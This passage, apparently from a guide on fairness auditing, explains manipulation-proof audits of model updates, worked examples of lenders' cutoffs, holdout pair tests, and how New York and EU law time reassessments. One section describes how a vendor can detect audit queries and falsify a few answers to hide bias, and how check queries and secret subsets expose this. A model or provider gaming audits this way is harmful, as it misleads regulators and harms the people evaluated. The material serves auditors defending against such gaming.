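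Even a real improvement may be limited to the task that was audited. A vendor that fixes gender classification has not necessarily fixed face matching, which is deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-matching algorithms and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Similarly, a vendor that removes a gap between groups in résumé scores may leave one in salary advice.

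### Audits designed to survive a change of model

Researchers have asked whether an auditor could design a test whose result would still hold after the vendor changed the model. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, study a company whose model h answers yes or no. The auditor wants to know the difference between two groups' rates of "yes":

μ(h) = P(h answers yes | group 1) − P(h answers yes | group 0)

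This usually describes two groups of real people, but it also covers a paired test. If group 1 is the test résumés with white names and group 0 is the same résumés with Black names, μ is the gap. According to *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), the approach extends to other differences of this form, such as a comparison of only qualified people.

After the audit, the company may switch to any model that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries and belongs to a class the auditor knows, such as all linear classifiers. The audit is manipulation-proof to within ε if μ for every such model is within ε of the auditor's estimate.

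Suppose a lender approves everyone whose credit score is at or above a cutoff, which is a whole number from 1 to 100. The auditor knows the form of the rule and the distribution of scores in each group, but not the cutoff. The auditor can find it in at most seven queries by asking about a score near the middle of the range and halving the remaining range each time. If a score of 62 gets a "no" and 63 gets a "yes", the cutoff is 63. As long as the lender keeps those two answers and still uses a cutoff, neither the cutoff nor μ can change.

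The auditor can often stop earlier. If the cutoffs that are still possible give values of μ between 8 and 10 points, an estimate of 9 is within 1 point of all of them. Yan and Zhang's best algorithm follows the same logic:

1. List every model in the class that agrees with the answers so far.
2. Choose the query that leaves the fewest further queries in the worst case.
3. Stop when the highest and lowest possible values of μ are at most 2ε apart.
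4. Report the midpoint.

Computing the best query takes too long for large classes, so Yan and Zhang also give a faster randomized algorithm that may need more queries.

A random sample offers no such protection. Suppose group 1 has 200 possible applicants, the auditor queries 100 of them at random, and the model class is broad enough to allow any combination of answers. The estimate will probably be accurate for the current model, but the company could then change its answers for the other 100 and move the group's approval rate by up to 50 percentage points. To guarantee an estimate within even 25 points, the auditor would have to query about half of all possible applicants.

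### Updates that preserve a fairness measure

Ajarra and Basu drop the requirement to keep old answers, because it can prevent almost any update. The company tells the auditor which class the new model will come from, but the auditor doesn't need to know what kind of model the company uses now. The auditor estimates μ for the current model from a random sample of its answers, then looks for models in the new class with the same μ to within ε. Ajarra and Basu call these models the prospect class. A weak audit requires the auditor to find only one of them, while a strong audit requires finding them all.

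Suppose the lender now uses an unknown model that approves group 1 more often than group 0 by 6 points. It tells the auditor that it will switch to a credit-score cutoff. The auditor calculates the approval rates for every possible cutoff, including these three:

| New cutoff | Group 1 approved | Group 0 approved | Difference | Group 0's rate divided by group 1's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90% | 84% | 6 points | 0.93 |
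| 63 | 60% | 48% | 12 points | 0.80 |
| 85 | 16% | 10% | 6 points | 0.63 |

Cutoffs of 40 and 85 both preserve the 6-point difference, so both belong to the prospect class. But the adverse impact ratio is 0.93 at a cutoff of 40, which approves most applicants, and drops to 0.63 at 85, which rejects most of them. The second ratio is well below the four-fifths threshold. An update that preserves one fairness measure can therefore make another much worse, so the auditor has to decide in advance which one matters.

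For a finite class of |F| models, the number of sampled answers that guarantees a weak audit to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, is on the order of:

(18 / ε²) × ln(8|F| / δ)

With 100 possible cutoffs, a margin of 5 points and 95% confidence, this comes to about 70,000. The formula covers the worst case, so real audits may need far fewer. In Ajarra and Basu's experiments, the original model was a logistic regression and the update was a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 answers, the estimates of μ were off by 2.3 points on criminal-justice data and 0.8 points on student data.

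For an infinite class, the number of samples needed depends on the SP dimension, Ajarra and Basu's measure of how many different patterns of group treatment the class can produce. If the class can produce every possible pattern of answers on input sets of any size, no number of samples is enough.

### What an outside tester of an API lacks

The two theories depend on cooperation that an outside tester usually doesn't get:

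| | Yan and Zhang | Ajarra and Basu | Outside tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of the current model | Known | Not needed | Unknown |
| Class of the next model | Same as the current one | The company reveals it | Unknown |
| Old answers to the test queries | The company must keep them | May change | May change |
| Repeated answers to one input | Always the same | May vary | Often vary |
| Distribution of inputs | Known | Random sample available | Known for the tester's own pairs, but not for real applicants |

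The most important missing information is the class of the next model, since nobody outside the company knows what kind of update will come next. Without that information, one version's answers put almost no limit on the next version's gap. Ajarra and Basu consider their method promising for language models but leave that application to future work.

A cooperative vendor could fill this gap by limiting itself to a small set of possible changes. For example, it could promise to keep the model fixed for a year and choose its hidden instructions only from a list of 20. An auditor could test every option with 1,000 pairs for about $640, at the prices used earlier. The result would then cover any change the vendor made, as long as it kept its promise.

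### If the vendor recognizes the test

Paired tests also assume that the vendor treats the auditor's queries like anyone else's, but a vendor that recognizes a test could answer it differently. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta monitored the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its public library of advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The regulators saw fewer scams, but Meta had not checked advertisements systematically.

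A company can spoil an audit by falsifying a few answers. To pass, it has to falsify at least (d − ε) × n answers, where d is the true difference between two groups' rates, ε is the largest difference the regulator accepts, and n is the number of queries in the smaller group. With 200 queries in each group, it can hide 1 percentage point of the difference by changing two answers.

Regulators can include check queries whose normal answers they already know, perhaps from an ordinary customer's account. If a company falsifies m of n answers and can't recognize the k check queries, the chance of catching at least one false answer is:

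1 − (1 − m/n)^k

If 25 of 2,000 answers are false, 50 check queries give a 47% chance of detection and 200 give a 92% chance. These figures assume that each input has one normal answer. If the model's outputs are random, the regulator has to compare how often each answer appears.

Godinot and colleagues propose a stronger protocol. The company must answer a large set of queries, and the regulator reads only a secret subset of the answers. A cryptographic method called private information retrieval keeps the company from learning which ones. To hide unfairness, the company would have to falsify many more answers, which makes detection more likely. The protocol requires a regulator with the power to impose it.

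In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) design an audit that tolerates some false answers. It compares members of different groups directly, and its guarantee holds only if the probability that the company falsifies any one comparison is below one half.

An outside tester can't impose a protocol, but can take simpler precautions:

- Finish collecting data before contacting the vendor.
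- Use an ordinary customer account and write requests the way customers do.
- Send each member of a pair in its own conversation, as in any paired audit.
- Ask a customer to send a random sample of the pairs from its own account during the same hours, and compare the gaps.
- Keep some pairs unpublished for a later test.

A difference between the two accounts doesn't prove deception, since vendors also route accounts to different versions for ordinary reasons. Comparing the accounts would also take about as many pairs from each as comparing two versions does, so a small sample would reveal only large differences.

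### Unpublished pairs

Unpublished pairs let an auditor check whether a vendor's fix works on inputs that it couldn't have prepared for. Keeping a file private isn't enough. Once the auditor sends a pair through an API, it has reached the vendor's servers. An anchor set is therefore useful for comparing versions precisely, but the vendor has already received it. Testing for fitting requires pairs that the auditor has never sent to the vendor. The auditor can prepare them as follows:

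1. Before the audit, split the résumés and names at random into two halves, so that neither half shares a résumé or a name with the other.
2. Store one half offline. Put a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, in the pre-registered plan.
3. Run the audit on the other half, and publish those pairs with the results and settings.
4. When the vendor announces a fix, send both halves to the new version in mixed order.
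5. Compare the two gaps.

If the gap has closed on both halves, the vendor has fixed more than the published examples. If it has closed only on the published half, the vendor may have fitted the system to those examples. Suppose the original gap was 2.5 points, and the new version's gap is 0.2 points on the published pairs and 2.4 on the unpublished ones. With 1,000 pairs in each half and 9.5% of them discordant, the standard error of the difference between the two gaps is about 1.4 points, so the 2.2-point difference would be only suggestive. For an 80% chance of detecting a 2.5-point difference, the auditor needs about 2,400 pairs in each half.

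The unpublished half is no longer new to the vendor after its first use, so the auditor has to prepare another set for the next fix. Both halves also come from the same pool, so if all the résumés are for warehouse jobs, a fix that works only for those jobs will pass. Similarly, new official portraits wouldn't reveal a problem with phone pictures. The auditor should therefore include other occupations or formats in some of the unpublished pairs and report the results for those pairs separately.

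Secrecy makes an audit harder to check. Amazon complained that it couldn't reproduce the re-audit's results and didn't know what threshold the re-audit had used. An auditor can give the vendor enough to examine the original finding by publishing the exact settings, the raw outputs and half of the pairs, and can publish the other half after the retest.

### How long a finding stands in law

New York City's Local Law 144 and the EU AI Act both require companies to repeat certain assessments, but neither sets an expiry date for an outside tester's finding. If an audit shows that a version favored white names in May, a fix in June doesn't change how that version treated the people it evaluated in May.

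Under the New York law, the independent audit of a hiring tool must be no more than a year old. It reports adverse impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. The law doesn't require a paired test, so an employer can comply without learning whether changing a name changes the score.

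The one-year limit depends on the audit's date, not the model's version. If the auditor finishes on January 10 and the vendor replaces the model on February 1, the employer can keep relying on the audit until the following January. For more than eleven months, the employer may be using a model that no auditor has tested.

The EU AI Act instead ties reassessment to changes in the system. It classes most hiring tools as high-risk, which means they must be assessed against the Act's requirements, normally by the provider itself. A new assessment is required after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider didn't foresee in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

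A model update therefore doesn't automatically require a new assessment. A company that builds a hiring tool on another vendor's alias has to judge whether each new model affects compliance. It could also plan for certain updates in its original assessment, though a general statement that the model may change probably wouldn't be enough. The Act doesn't require paired tests, but running the same pairs on both versions would give the company evidence about whether the update introduced discrimination.

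The Act originally set these duties to begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for systems such as hiring tools. Anyone relying on the reassessment rule will need to check which date applies.
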